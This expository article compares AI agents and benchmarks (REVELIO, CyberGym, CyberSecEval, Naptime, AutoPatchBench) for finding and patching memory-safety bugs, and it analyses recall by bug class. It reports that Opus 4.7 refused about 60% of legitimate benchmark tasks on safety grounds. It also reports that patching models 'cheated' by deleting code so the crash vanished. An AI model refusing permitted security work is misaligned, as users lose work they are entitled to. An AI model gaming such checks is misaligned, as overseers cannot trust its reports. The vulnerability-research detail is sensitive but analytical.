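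Hou and colleagues tested REVELIO and three general coding agents on 100 projects from CyberGym, a benchmark of known bugs in open-source software. They told the systems which file contained each project's one known bug. A second test used ten CVEs disclosed after all the models involved had been released. The costs below are approximate totals for the 100 projects, calculated from the published cost per confirmed bug.

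| System | Known bugs recalled | All bugs confirmed | False reports | Total cost | Recent CVEs recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVELIO | 69% | 175 | 0% | $1,590 | 9 of 10 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 53% | 55 | 49% | $890 | 7 of 10 |
| Codex, GPT 5.5 | 39% | 39 | 60% | $350 | 6 of 10 |
| Sorcar, Opus 4.7 | 31% | 31 | 28% | $190 | 2 of 10 |

REVELIO has no false reports because it counts a bug only if the sanitizer reports it. Applying the same rule to Claude Code's output would remove all 52 invalid claims. Recall would stay at 53%, because Hou and colleagues counted only reproducible bugs as found. The difference in recall is therefore more informative than the difference in false reports.

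Some of that difference may come from spending. REVELIO cost nearly twice as much in total as Claude Code and about eight times as much as Sorcar, although its cost per confirmed bug was similar because it confirmed many more bugs. Hou and colleagues don't report what the other agents would have found with a second or third run. Claude Code was also at a disadvantage because Opus 4.7 refused about 60% of the tasks on safety grounds. The team used the older Opus 4.6 instead for the tasks that failed.

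Revealing the file makes the task easier for every system, so none of these figures is a recall rate for a whole project. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this, though they also write that agents are close to solving memory-safety detection if CyberGym is representative. The sample is also slightly flawed, because the 100 projects include the ten that the team used to choose REVELIO's settings, and one of those ten appears in the list twice. Without those ten, REVELIO's recall would fall only to about 67%, assuming it found the same nine of their bugs both times.

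Memorization from training is unlikely to explain REVELIO's results on the ten CVEs, since the CVEs were new and web search was off. Ten CVEs are too few to rank the systems precisely. REVELIO beat Claude Code by two bugs, and four of the ten CVEs are in two source files.

### Instructions or enforcement

Hou and colleagues also tested whether a good prompt could replace REVELIO's workflow. They used Sonnet 4.6 throughout, apparently on the ten projects from the settings trial. The first prompt only asked for memory errors with PoVs. The second described the two phases, and the third also told the model to list its suspicions before testing them. The last version was REVELIO itself, where a program controls each step.

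| Version | Bugs confirmed | Known bugs recalled | False reports | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 6 | 60% | 33% | $16.74 |
| Two phases described | 7 | 60% | 22% | $14.67 |
| Written list first | 11 | 60% | 31% | $10.57 |
| Enforced workflow | 14 | 80% | 0% | $8.43 |

This comparison is fairer than the larger one because the four versions cost about the same in total, between $100 and $118. Better prompts led to more confirmed bugs but didn't raise recall of the known ones. The enforced workflow raised recall, but only from six bugs to eight. Another trial on ten projects suggests how much chance matters at this scale. Testing ten suspicions per project instead of five lowered recall from 90% to 80%, although the first five of the ten should have been just as good.

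Changing the model that builds the PoVs had a bigger effect. REVELIO found three of the ten known bugs when Haiku both proposed and confirmed them, and nine when Sonnet did the confirming. If Haiku proposed roughly the same bugs both times, its proposals in the first trial also included at least nine of the ten, but it could confirm only three. On that assumption, *s* in the formula above was at least 0.9, and *c* rose from about a third to at least 0.9. A system like this can therefore have low recall even when its model is good at spotting bugs in code, and a class of bugs that is hard to trigger will seem hard to understand.

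### Nineteen new bugs

Hou and colleagues tested whether REVELIO could find unknown bugs by running it on seven complete projects that OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing for five to eight years. The projects ranged from 25,000 to 911,000 lines. REVELIO found 19 new bugs, not counting 16 null-pointer bugs that the team reported as ordinary defects. The runs cost about $300 in total and took a median of 65 minutes per project. Maintainers confirmed and fixed ten of the 19 bugs within about two weeks.

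| Project | Labelled integer (8) | Labelled bounds (11) |
|---|---|---|
| DNSMasq, network services | | Log buffer overflow |
| OpenEXR, images | Shift exponent | String-prefix read |
| Poppler, PDF files | Width multiplication; shift exponent | |
| assimp, 3D models | Underflow on an empty URI | |
| cairo, 2D graphics | Overflow in a negation, a subtraction, an addition and a multiplication | Font-name read |
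| libheif, images | | Chunk count; *component-ID wraparound*; sample mismatch; *tile-count wraparound*; *unchecked size overflow* |
| The Sleuth Kit, disk forensics | | *Signed-offset bypass*; inodes per block; update-sequence array |

None of the 19 finds is labelled a lifetime error. Hou and colleagues say they assigned labels by root cause, but the titles of the four finds in italics suggest that their root cause was an arithmetic error. Counting those four as integer errors would raise that category from 8 to 12 of the 19 and reduce bounds errors from 11 to 7.

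The titles alone can't settle this. Both wraparounds are probably integer errors. A "signed-offset bypass" could be a bad conversion or, as in `read_slot`, a missing test for negative numbers, which would make it a bounds error. "Size overflow" might mean that a calculation overflowed or that an array did. The existing bounds labels therefore more likely include between two and four integer errors. At least one of the other libheif finds is clearly a bounds error. NVD's *CVE-2026-41071 Detail* explains that a file can declare more samples than its chunk table contains, and the program reads past the end because it doesn't compare the two.

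Integer errors also make up a large share partly because some of them are easy to confirm. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reports a signed overflow or a bad shift as soon as it happens, whether or not the result affects memory. Several of the cairo bugs are in calculations of slopes and line widths, where a wrong number may only spoil the drawing. Seven of the eight bugs labelled integer are rated moderate on the standard severity scale, compared with five of the eleven labelled bounds. These results therefore show that REVELIO can confirm arithmetic errors in well-tested code, but they are weaker evidence that it is good at the silent ones that lead to memory corruption.

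The absence of lifetime errors is easy to over-interpret. If 7% of the bugs that REVELIO could find in such projects were lifetime errors, and each find were independent, the chance of seeing none in 19 would be

0.93¹⁹ ≈ 0.25

There was a one-in-four chance that the 19 bugs REVELIO found would include no lifetime errors, so this result is no reason to think that it cannot find them. The result would be surprising, with a probability below 5%, only if lifetime errors made up more than about 15% of the findable bugs. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because ten of the 19 bugs come from two projects, cairo and libheif, and bugs in the same project tend to be alike.

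The choice of projects probably matters more. Most of the seven read files or draw pictures, and their test harnesses typically process one input and then clean up, so there are few chances to use an object after freeing it. A browser's JavaScript engine, where Anthropic began its Firefox search, creates and destroys objects for as long as a script runs.

REVELIO's prompts cover use-after-free and double-free bugs, so a lack of instruction doesn't explain why it missed them. Its review may still favour bounds errors, because its parser flags unchecked arguments but nothing comparable traces what happens to an object after a `free`. Recall on known lifetime errors would show whether that matters, but Hou and colleagues do not break down the 69% by bug class.

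## What CyberSecEval's memory-corruption tests measure

REVELIO's results aren't broken down by bug class. CyberSecEval 2, an older benchmark from Meta, gives separate scores for "buffer overflow" and "memory corruption", but its tests don't support reading the first as skill with bounds errors and the second as skill with lifetime and integer errors. CyberSecEval is a series of security tests for language models. The first version came out in December 2023 and tested whether models write insecure code and whether they help with cyberattacks. CyberSecEval 2 followed in April 2024 and added the tests on C and C++ programs that produce these two scores.

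### Toy programs with a planted bug

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) describes a generator that writes small programs at random, so that no model can have memorised the answers in training. For each program, the generator also produces an input that triggers the bug, which proves that the task has a solution. The model sees the source code but not this input. According to Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Google's Project Zero, the model has to reply with a single string and may not write out any reasoning. According to Meta's *Vulnerability Exploitation*, the test feeds the string to the compiled program and gives a score between 0 and 1.

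Every buffer-overflow program contains a bounds error. The program stores several local variables in random order in memory, next to an array that the input can overrun. An input that changes one of these variables, the target, earns 0.5, and an input that sets it to a required value earns 1. The model therefore has to work out exactly how long the input should be and which bytes represent the required value.

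The memory-corruption category mixes handwritten programs with generated ones, each of which contains one planted bug. The model has to make the program crash, and there is no partial credit. Bhatt and colleagues name buffer overflow and integer overflow as examples of bugs in this category. They don't say which types the generator plants or how many programs contain each, and they never mention use-after-free or double-free. They also say they weren't trying to cover every class of bug.

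Glazunov and Brand reproduce one of the generated memory-corruption programs. Its central lines are:

```cpp
char* buffer1 = new char[0x20];      /* 32 bytes */
char* buffer2 = new char[0x20];
strcpy(buffer2, "BBBB");
strcpy(buffer1, content.c_str());    /* no length check */
```

The last line copies text from the input into a 32-byte block without checking the text's length, so this is also a bounds error, and the two categories overlap. The buffer-overflow category isolates bounds errors, but no category isolates integer errors, and the paper doesn't show that the suite contains any lifetime errors.

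### The published scores

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, published the scores of ten models in both categories.

| Model | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 0.002 | 0.236 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.000 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.047 | 0.160 |
| Mistral Large | 0.021 | 0.158 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 0.005 | 0.151 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.007 | 0.143 |
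| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.018 | 0.139 |
| CodeLlama 70B | 0.015 | 0.137 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.007 | 0.124 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.002 | 0.113 |

On average, the models scored about 0.16 on memory corruption and 0.01 on buffer overflow. If these categories were bug classes, the scores would imply that bounds errors are by far the harder kind, which is the opposite of the usual hypothesis.

Mistral Small's first place in memory corruption is odd, because it scored below GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large on every other exploitation test in the same file, and scored almost nothing on buffer overflow. Its unrounded memory-corruption score is exactly what 41 successes in 174 answers would give, and GPT-4 Turbo's is what 41 in 257 would give. If those are the real counts, the two models solved the same number of tasks, and Mistral Small ranks higher only because the scoring counted fewer of its answers. The scoring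 may have dropped replies that were not in the required format. CodeLlama 34B's score matches 49 successes in 246 answers, so it may have solved more tasks than either.

Bhatt and colleagues concluded that none of the models did very well and that models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

### Project Naptime

Glazunov and Brand thought the tests were unrealistically difficult for a different reason: how the task was posed. CyberSecEval 2 gave the model one reply with no intermediate steps, whereas a human researcher forms a guess, tries it and corrects it. In June 2024 they reran both categories with Project Naptime, an agent system they had been building since mid-2023.

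Naptime gives the model a code browser, a Python tool and a debugger. The code browser shows the source of any function and finds the places that refer to it. The Python tool runs scripts, which can do exact calculations and write test inputs. The debugger lets the model run the program on an input and inspect variables at chosen points. When the model reports success, a separate controller checks whether the program met the goal. Each attempt can have up to 16 steps, and Glazunov and Brand gave each model up to 20 separate attempts at a program.

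Glazunov and Brand reported that the top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflow and from 0.24 to 0.76 on memory corruption. These comparisons overstate the tools' effect, partly because the models were allowed 20 attempts for the new scores. The memory-corruption comparison is also between different models. Mistral Small scored the original 0.24, while GPT-4 Turbo scored the new 0.76, up from 0.16. Glazunov and Brand also changed the memory-corruption programs by compiling them with AddressSanitizer.

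That last change alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32, with the original prompt and no tools. In the program above, a short overflow normally stops the program only if it leaves one particular string in the second block. With AddressSanitizer, any write past the end of `buffer1` stops it. So the original test had apparently scored about half of the inputs that broke a memory rule as failures.

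The test also counted some successes that had nothing to do with memory. Many of the generated programs contained a helper function, `decode_char`, that converts hexadecimal digits to numbers and fails an assertion on any other character. The programs often passed the model's input straight to this function, so a single wrong character caused a crash and earned full marks. When Glazunov and Brand removed the assertion and reran the tests, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

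They also ran the original prompt with 20 attempts, which makes a fairer comparison possible. The memory-corruption figures below all use AddressSanitizer.

| Test and model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
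| Memory corruption as published, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption as published, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Memory corruption without the assertion, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Memory corruption without the assertion, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

### Tools, reasoning and repeated attempts

GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score on buffer overflow rose from 0.02 to 0.71 with Naptime, which let it calculate the input with a script, run the program, see how far off it was and try again. The model was the same, so its low original score can't have reflected the limit of what it understood about unchecked copies. The original test mostly measured whether a model could work out exact bytes without running code, rather than whether it noticed the bug.

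The program above expects a four-byte number, then a four-byte length, then text of that length. Under the original prompt, GPT-4 answered with four Bs and a long run of As, which looks like an attempt to overrun the block. The program read the first four As as a length of 1,094,795,585, found far less text than that, and rejected the input before reaching the copy. GPT-4 may well have recognised the bug, but it got the file format wrong and scored 0.

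The improvement can't all be credited to tools, because Naptime also let the models reason in writing. Glazunov and Brand didn't publish a run with written reasoning and no tools, so their results don't show how much each contributed. The wording of the task also affected scores. The original buffer-overflow prompt, which they kept for Naptime, doesn't mention that the program has a vulnerability. When they added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model, improved from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 with 20 attempts, so part of its low score came from not knowing what it was supposed to do.

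A model also has to be able to use the tools it is given. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 on buffer overflow with Naptime and 20 attempts, compared with 0.19 without Naptime. Glazunov and Brand explain that an agent has to request the source, write valid Python, run the program and report the result, and that smaller models rarely do all of this without a mistake.

On memory corruption, tools made little difference to a single attempt, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with them. They helped only over repeated attempts. Without tools and with the assertion removed, GPT-4 Turbo solved 26% of the programs on one attempt. If each program had a 26% chance of being solved each time, 20 independent attempts would solve more than 99% of them, but the model solved only 32%. It must have been solving nearly the same programs every time. With Naptime, it solved 32% on one attempt and 55% over 20. The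 model could therefore solve more of the programs with tools, though it still failed on most of them in any one attempt.

Repetition inflated the buffer-overflow scores in a different way. An input earns 0.5 if its length falls within a particular range of four bytes, and a model that varies its guesses will sometimes hit that range by luck. Glazunov and Brand got only these partial successes from the original prompt. GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.20 in 20 attempts while Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed at 0.02, because GPT-4 Turbo's guesses varied more.

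### Why the gap between the categories says little about bug classes

In the published results, GPT-4 Turbo scored higher on memory corruption (0.16) than on buffer overflow (0.05). With Naptime, 20 attempts and the assertion removed, it scored much lower on memory corruption (0.55) than on buffer overflow (1.00). The gap probably doesn't measure how hard each bug class is to understand, because giving the same model a debugger should not have reversed it.

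The scoring rules explain the reversal better. To solve a buffer-overflow program, a model must put an exact value in an exact place, which is very hard to do by guessing but easy with a script and a debugger. A memory-corruption program only has to crash, which a model can sometimes cause by luck. But the generated programs can also require the input to meet several conditions before it reaches the bug, and a debugger doesn't remove those conditions.

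Neither score measures how well a model reviews code. Every test program contains a bug, so the tests produce no false-positive rate, and a model that flags all code as buggy is not penalized. The programs are also short and always receive their input in the same way. Glazunov and Brand point out that much of real security research is finding the right place to look and working out what an attacker can control. They compare solving these isolated challenges to running a fuzzer on one component during a manual review.

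### CyberSecEval 3

In July 2024, a month after Naptime, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested Meta's new Llama 3 models on the same kinds of toy programs. The paper reports that the largest, Llama 3 405B, did better than GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the margin as 22% in one place and 23% in another. These figures cover all the exploitation challenges, including string puzzles and database attacks in Python and JavaScript, so they don't measure performance on bounds errors in particular, let alone lifetime or integer errors.

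Wan and colleagues kept the single prompt without tools, though they acknowledged that Naptime had shown better results with tools and said they planned to explore this later. They listed the test's limits, including that toy programs don't reflect the scale of real code. They also wrote that finding real vulnerabilities takes repeated feedback from analysis tools, which they considered beyond what models could then do. Less than three months later, Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, used that kind of feedback to find the SQLite bug in `seriesBestIndex`.

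### AutoPatchBench

CyberSecEval 4, from April 2025, includes Meta's *AutoPatchBench*, a test on real programs. It contains 136 C and C++ bugs that OSS-Fuzz found in open-source projects, together with the developers' fixes. The model receives the crash report and has to write a patch, but doesn't have to find or trigger the bug. Because a correct patch repairs the root cause, this tests whether the model understands that cause.

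Meta also built a simple patching program as a baseline. It asks the model to rewrite one of the functions named in the stack trace, which lists the calls in progress when the program crashed. It then compiles the result and reruns the input that caused the crash. If either step fails, it sends the model the error and asks it to try again. Meta tested several models this way on the 113 bugs whose cause lies within a single function.

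Each model's patches stopped the crash in about 60% of cases. Meta then ran a fuzzer on each patched program for ten minutes. It also ran the program and the developers' fixed version on many inputs, checking whether variables and return values matched once the patched code had finished. Only 5% to 11% of the bugs, depending on the model, had a patch that passed both checks. Gemini 1.5 Pro's patches stopped the crash for 61.1% of the bugs but passed both checks for 5.3%.

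Even these figures may be too high. Llama 4 Maverick produced 73 patches, of which 44 passed the fuzzing and 12 also passed the comparison. Security experts read the 44 and accepted five, or about 4% of the 113 bugs. All five were among the 12. In some cases the model had removed or changed code so that the crash no longer occurred, which Meta calls cheating. A bounds check inside the picture loader's loop would be such a patch.

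These results are for a basic program and the models of early 2025. Automated patching has since come into regular use. According to Google's *From finding to fixing*, OSS-Fuzz now attaches patches from an AI system called CodeMender to eligible reports of memory-safety bugs.

AutoPatchBench can't yet show whether some classes of bug are harder to repair than others. Its bugs cover 11 crash types, but Meta doesn't give the number of bugs or the results for each type. Meta's documentation for the benchmark, *AutoPatch*, lists the statistics that a run produces, and none of them are broken down by type either. It also gives slightly higher bug counts, with 142 in the full set and 120 in the simpler one.

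Sorting the results by crash type would help only partly, because an integer error like the one in `load_items` would appear as a heap overflow. The selection of bugs probably also matters, because Meta kept only crashes that occur consistently, which would exclude many races between threads and therefore some lifetime errors.

The baseline may put lifetime errors at a further disadvantage. When a program uses freed memory, the function that freed it has often returned, so it isn't in the crash's stack trace. AddressSanitizer reports where the `free` happened, but Meta describes giving the model only the functions in the crash's stack trace. Meta found that frequently none of those functions contained the cause of the crash, but doesn't say which kinds of bug this affected most.

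### Scores for current models

Anyone can still run the 2024 tests. Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI evaluations that the UK AI Security Institute helped to create, includes the exploitation tasks, and its maintainers were still updating the CyberSecEval 2 code in February 2026. Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval_2* lists no scores for current models, however. Hugging Face's *CyberSecEval 2* invited developers to submit results to its leaderboard, but the ten models in its results file are all from the generation of GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 or earlier.

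Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4* has newer results, but none from memory-corruption tests. In April 2026 its maintainers tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on eight tasks such as phishing, malware analysis and writing secure code. They left out patching because their prototype didn't give the model the source code or check whether a patch worked.

GPT-4 Turbo with tools already solved all of the buffer-overflow programs in 2024, so testing newer models on them would add little information. Scores on the memory-corruption programs were lower, but models that find unknown bugs in FreeBSD and Firefox would probably solve most of those too.

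The generator could be useful for comparing bug classes if the test around it were changed. Each generated program contains one planted bug, so the results could be split by type. The types would have to include lifetime errors, and all of them would need the same condition for success, such as a sanitizer report. Repaired copies of the programs could be used to measure false reports. Such a test could show whether a model has more trouble triggering one class than another when everything else is equal. It wouldn't show how well the model finds bugs in a large program, where the `free` or the size calculation may be several files away. Benchmarks built from real bugs, such as CyberGym, come closer to measuring that. CyberGym contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 projects, according to Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*.

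## Testing on known bugs whether some classes are harder

A benchmark of known bugs can measure recall, because the tester knows what there is to find. Comparing recall between classes is harder. If the lifetime errors in a benchmark come from browsers and the bounds errors come from image decoders, a gap in recall may be due to differences between the programs rather than between the types of error.

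### What a fair comparison needs

The tester should label bugs by root cause, because one mistake can produce several kinds of crash. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) describes a program that uses a signed length to allocate and copy memory but never rejects negative values. In a 32-bit build, a length of −2^31 becomes a request for 2 GiB, and the program runs out of memory. With a length of −805,306,368, AddressSanitizer reports a copy of negative size. Both failures come from the same integer error, and one check for negative lengths would prevent them.

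Each bug also needs a repaired counterpart, and the reviewer should judge both versions without being told which is which. Otherwise a model that flags every function containing `free` would seem excellent at finding lifetime errors. De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Here, Then Decide*, tested small "decision models", which answer a fixed question about a piece of code with a score instead of text. Their main model, Intern-Decision-4B, scored vulnerable C and C++ functions above unrelated harmless ones in 73% of comparisons, counting ties as half. When they compared vulnerable functions with repaired ones, the figure fell to 56%, where guessing would give 50%.

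One of their pairs comes from cJSON, a JSON parsing library. A loop should stop at the first character that isn't a digit, but part of its test checks `pointer[0]` instead of `pointer[position]`. Letters can therefore pass as digits and become part of an array index, which may then be out of bounds. The fix changes only that expression. The model scored the faulty version 0.307 and the repaired version 0.294, so its score depended much more on the kind of code than on the mistake in it. De Wachter and colleagues cite several earlier benchmarks in which larger language models had the same weakness.

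The tester also has to check that the fix removed the bug. Ding and Wu audited CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 real bugs, and found 217 tasks in which the "fixed" program still contained all or part of the intended defect. In htslib, a library for genetic data, the fix rejects a position below 0, but the code then subtracts 1 before using it, so a position of 0 still makes it read `ref[-1]`. A reviewer who flagged the fixed version would be right, but a tester who assumed the fix worked would count a false positive. Ding and Wu sorted 178 of the 217 cases by what the fix had missed, and half were insufficient bounds checks. Assuming that such fixes worked could therefore make reviewers seem to raise too many false alarms about bounds errors.

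The bugs in each class should come from the same projects, sit in functions of similar length, and have a similar distance between cause and effect. But matching on distance removes part of what makes many lifetime errors hard to find, such as a `free` in another file. A good study would therefore publish results with and without this matching. If models still found fewer lifetime errors after matching, that would suggest they reason less well about lifetimes themselves. The unmatched result would show only that typical lifetime errors are harder to find, which may be what a maintainer wants to know.

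### How many bugs, and how many runs

Suppose a model's true recall is *p*₁ on one class and *p*₂ on another. The usual approximation for the number of bugs needed in each class is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that if there were no gap, the test would wrongly report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a gap that exists. To tell 70% recall from 60%, the tester needs

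*n* = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 353 bugs per class

Telling 70% from 50% takes only about 90 per class, but telling 70% from 65% takes about 1,370.

These numbers assume that the bugs are independent, but bugs in the same project tend to resemble each other, and CyberGym averages eight per project. If the correlation between results within a project were 0.1, the sample would have to be 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7 times as large, or about 600 bugs per class.

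More runs can't replace more bugs. If a tester runs a model *r* times on each of *m* bugs, the variance of the average success rate is

*V*(between bugs) / *m* + *V*(within a bug) / (*m* × *r*)

Extra runs reduce only the second term. Semgrep's 40 runs on the OpenBSD function give useful information about one integer error, but even 4,000 runs on it couldn't show whether integer errors in general are harder to find.

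Semgrep's results show why the amount of code has to match, since some models recognised the FreeBSD bounds error only when given the function alone. Semgrep sells a code scanner, so it may benefit if customers believe models need another tool to choose the code they are given. But De Wachter and colleagues cite independent work in which isolating the function helped both open and leading commercial models.

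### Short test programs

In *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, Li and Song (2026) tested a system called NLForge on C programs from SV-COMP 2026, a competition for software-verification tools. NLForge starts with the functions that call no others. For each function, a language model summarises what the function allocates, frees and initialises, and what must be true before another function may call it, for example that the caller has not already freed `p`. When the model reaches a function that calls others, it reads their summaries instead of their code.

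With Claude Sonnet 4.6, NLForge had 1,262 true positives and 4 false negatives. Li and Song define a positive as a program that satisfies the safety property, but their discussion and scoring rule make sense only if a positive is a detected bug. On that reading, the results are:

| Program family | Bugs missed | Sound cases flagged | Share of reports that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet, synthetic tests | 0 of 921 | 98 of 928 | 10% |
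| Data structures | 4 of 259 | 251 of 569 | 50% |
| Control flow | 0 of 86 | 5 of 23 | 5% |
| All | 4 of 1,266 | 354 of 1,520 | 22% |

With only four bugs missed, recall can differ only slightly between classes, unless one class contains very few bugs. False reports vary much more between program families. Half of the reports on data-structure programs were wrong. These programs require reasoning about linked lists, aliases and which function owns an object, as do lifetime errors, so the model may have difficulty with lifetimes. But the data-structure programs also include arrays, and the tests cover memory leaks and null pointers as well as the three classes.

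Li and Song checked integer overflow as a separate property, so their results could be partly split by bug class. They report 99.8% recall for a single property covering out-of-bounds access, null pointers, use-after-free and invalid frees, but give no recall figure for integer overflow.

Recall can also easily change with a model's readiness to report a bug. GPT-5.4 missed 165 bugs, or 13%, but flagged only 230 sound cases. On data structures, giving Sonnet NLForge's summaries instead of the whole program at once cut its misses from 13 to 6 but raised its false reports from 110 to 206. Comparing classes without counting false reports would make this look like a clear improvement.

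De Wachter and colleagues ran pilots that come closer to separating bounds from integer errors. Conventional programs first searched the code for suspicious patterns, and the decision model then ranked the functions those programs selected. People and stronger models examined the top of each list for promising leads.

| Shape | Leads in a random sample | Leads at the top of the ranked list |
|---|---|---|
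| Fixed buffer written with a length from the input | 1 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Arithmetic on a length that can wrap | 2 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Untrusted size used in a memory operation | 3% | 24% of 25 |

The fixed-buffer list includes the project that the team used to validate that search. Without it, only 4 of 24 candidates were leads. On that count, the search for wrapping arithmetic had about as good a yield as the bounds search, though the two differed in other ways. None of the three patterns involves lifetimes. The figures measure the quality of the reports, not recall, because nobody knows how many bugs the lists missed.

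To measure recall, the team took 75 publicly known memory-safety bugs and checked whether the top 25 candidates for each bug's project included a function changed by the fix. They did for 16 bugs, compared with 11 expected if the same lists were ordered randomly. Most of the misses occurred because the conventional search never selected the function, so breaking recall down by class would mainly measure the search programs.

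### Real bugs by crash type

CyberGym, the source of REVELIO's 100 test projects, is the largest of these tests on real programs. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, took its bugs from OSS-Fuzz and list 28 crash types. Grouped by class, they come to:

| Crash class | Crash types included | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | Overflows and underflows of heap, stack, global and container memory; index out of bounds | 805 |
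| Lifetime | Heap use-after-free (118); double-free (23); use of a local variable after its function or block has ended (14) | 155 |
| Possibly integer | Negative size passed to a function | 17 |
| Other or unclear | Uninitialised value (287); access to a wild address (190); seven rarer types (53) | 530 |

Wang, Shi and colleagues warn that these types may not reflect root causes. No type is called integer overflow, so the integer errors must be counted under other types. In one of them, an unsigned loop index wraps around in nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic. Any of the three classes of error could produce a wild address, which is one far from any valid object.

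The benchmark therefore has more than enough bounds crashes to compare 70% with 60%, but fewer than half the lifetime crashes needed. For integer errors, someone would first have to read the fixes and relabel the bugs.

An appendix to the paper gives success rates for the ten most common crash types, using Claude Sonnet 4 in an agent called OpenHands. These seven have a clear crash class:

| Crash type | Bugs | Reproduced |
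|---|---|---|
| Heap overflow, read | 458 | 17.9% |
| Heap overflow, write | 116 | 19.0% |
| Stack overflow, read | 66 | 10.6% |
| Stack overflow, write | 52 | 25.0% |
| Index out of bounds | 48 | 16.7% |
| Global overflow, read | 43 | 16.3% |
| Heap use-after-free, read | 110 | 15.5% |

The agent succeeded in 139 of 783 cases (17.8%) across the six bounds types combined, and in 17 of 110 (15.5%) for use-after-free. The difference is 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to +10, so the agent may have been somewhat worse at use-after-free, equally good, or slightly better. If the true rates were 17.8% and 15.5%, a test would need about 4,100 bugs per class to detect the difference reliably. Success rates vary much more among the bounds types, from 10.6% to 25.0%.

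These rates measure only part of what a reviewer does. In CyberGym's main task, the agent receives a description of the bug, often with its type, approximate location and cause, and has to build an input that triggers it. The task therefore tests mainly *c* in the earlier formula, recall = *s* × *c*, which is the ability to confirm a suspected bug, because the agent already knows from the description what to suspect. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the bugs with a description but only 3.5% without one.

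A fuzzer found every bug in CyberGym, and Wang, Shi and colleagues kept only those that the fuzzer's input still triggered. This filter probably excludes many races between threads, and the lifetime errors that remain may be unusually easy to trigger.

### From 22% to 85%

In the original paper, GPT-5 had the best score on a sample of 300 bugs, at 22.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score on the full set, at 17.9%. In November 2026, Ding and Wu reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reached 85.3% on the full set. Some of the increase came from a larger budget. The earlier agents had at most 100 steps per bug, whereas GLM-5.3 had up to four hours and no step limit.

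CyberGym counts an input as a success if it crashes the vulnerable program but not the fixed one. Ding and Wu checked whether each crash came from the intended bug. In one task, the intended bug was in the code that reads one kind of font table in HarfBuzz, a text-rendering library. GLM-5.3's input crashed a different font parser. The input passed only because the fixed version also repaired that second bug.

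Of the 1,286 successes, 89 apparently triggered the wrong bug, and another 10 had too little evidence to tell. Without those 99, the score is 78.8%. A language model made many of these judgements, and nobody has independently checked them. The corrected score is therefore approximate, but it is still more than three times the best score of 2025.

The audit also found inconsistent materials in 338 tasks, or 22.4%. In 205 of them, the fixed program still contained a bug that matched the description. In 110, the description and the fix concerned a different bug from the one in the crash report. The other 23 had a misleading description or an unrelated fix.

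The 110 mismatched tasks could distort a comparison between classes. In a task based on the emulator QEMU, the crash report describes a use-after-free in a simulated network card, but the listed fix changes how QEMU calculates the address at which it loads a program. Labelling bugs by their listed fixes would put this one in the wrong class, so root-cause labels are reliable only if each crash is matched to the right fix.

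Ding and Wu don't break the 85.3% down by crash type, but a breakdown would be worthwhile. With success rates near 80%, 805 bounds crashes and 155 lifetime crashes are enough to reliably detect a gap of about ten points between the two types, assuming the bugs are independent. The 17 negative-size crashes are enough to detect only a very large gap.

### Searching without a description

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find bugs without a description. The agents received only the source code and a working build, and had to find a memory error, write an input that triggered it and repair it. The benchmark has 920 known bugs from 139 projects. Each attempt was limited to 90 minutes and $10, except in one set of runs without a cost limit.

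| Model | Triggered any bug | Also repaired it, with the project's tests passing | Repair also stopped the intended crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |

When the agents received the crash report and the input that caused the crash, they repaired 83% to 87% of the bugs. Finding and triggering the intended bug was therefore much harder than repairing it.

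The last column is the closest to recall but probably understates it, because an agent could stop after one bug and many of these programs contain several. An agent that found an easy bounds error before it reached the intended use-after-free would fail the last test, even if it could have found both. Shi and colleagues suggest asking agents to report as many bugs as possible, which would reduce this problem.

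They publish no results by crash type. If they did, only the last column would be useful for comparing classes, because the other columns count any bug the agent found, which may belong to a different class from the intended one. The agents were told in the prompt to look for buffer overflow, use-after-free and integer overflow.

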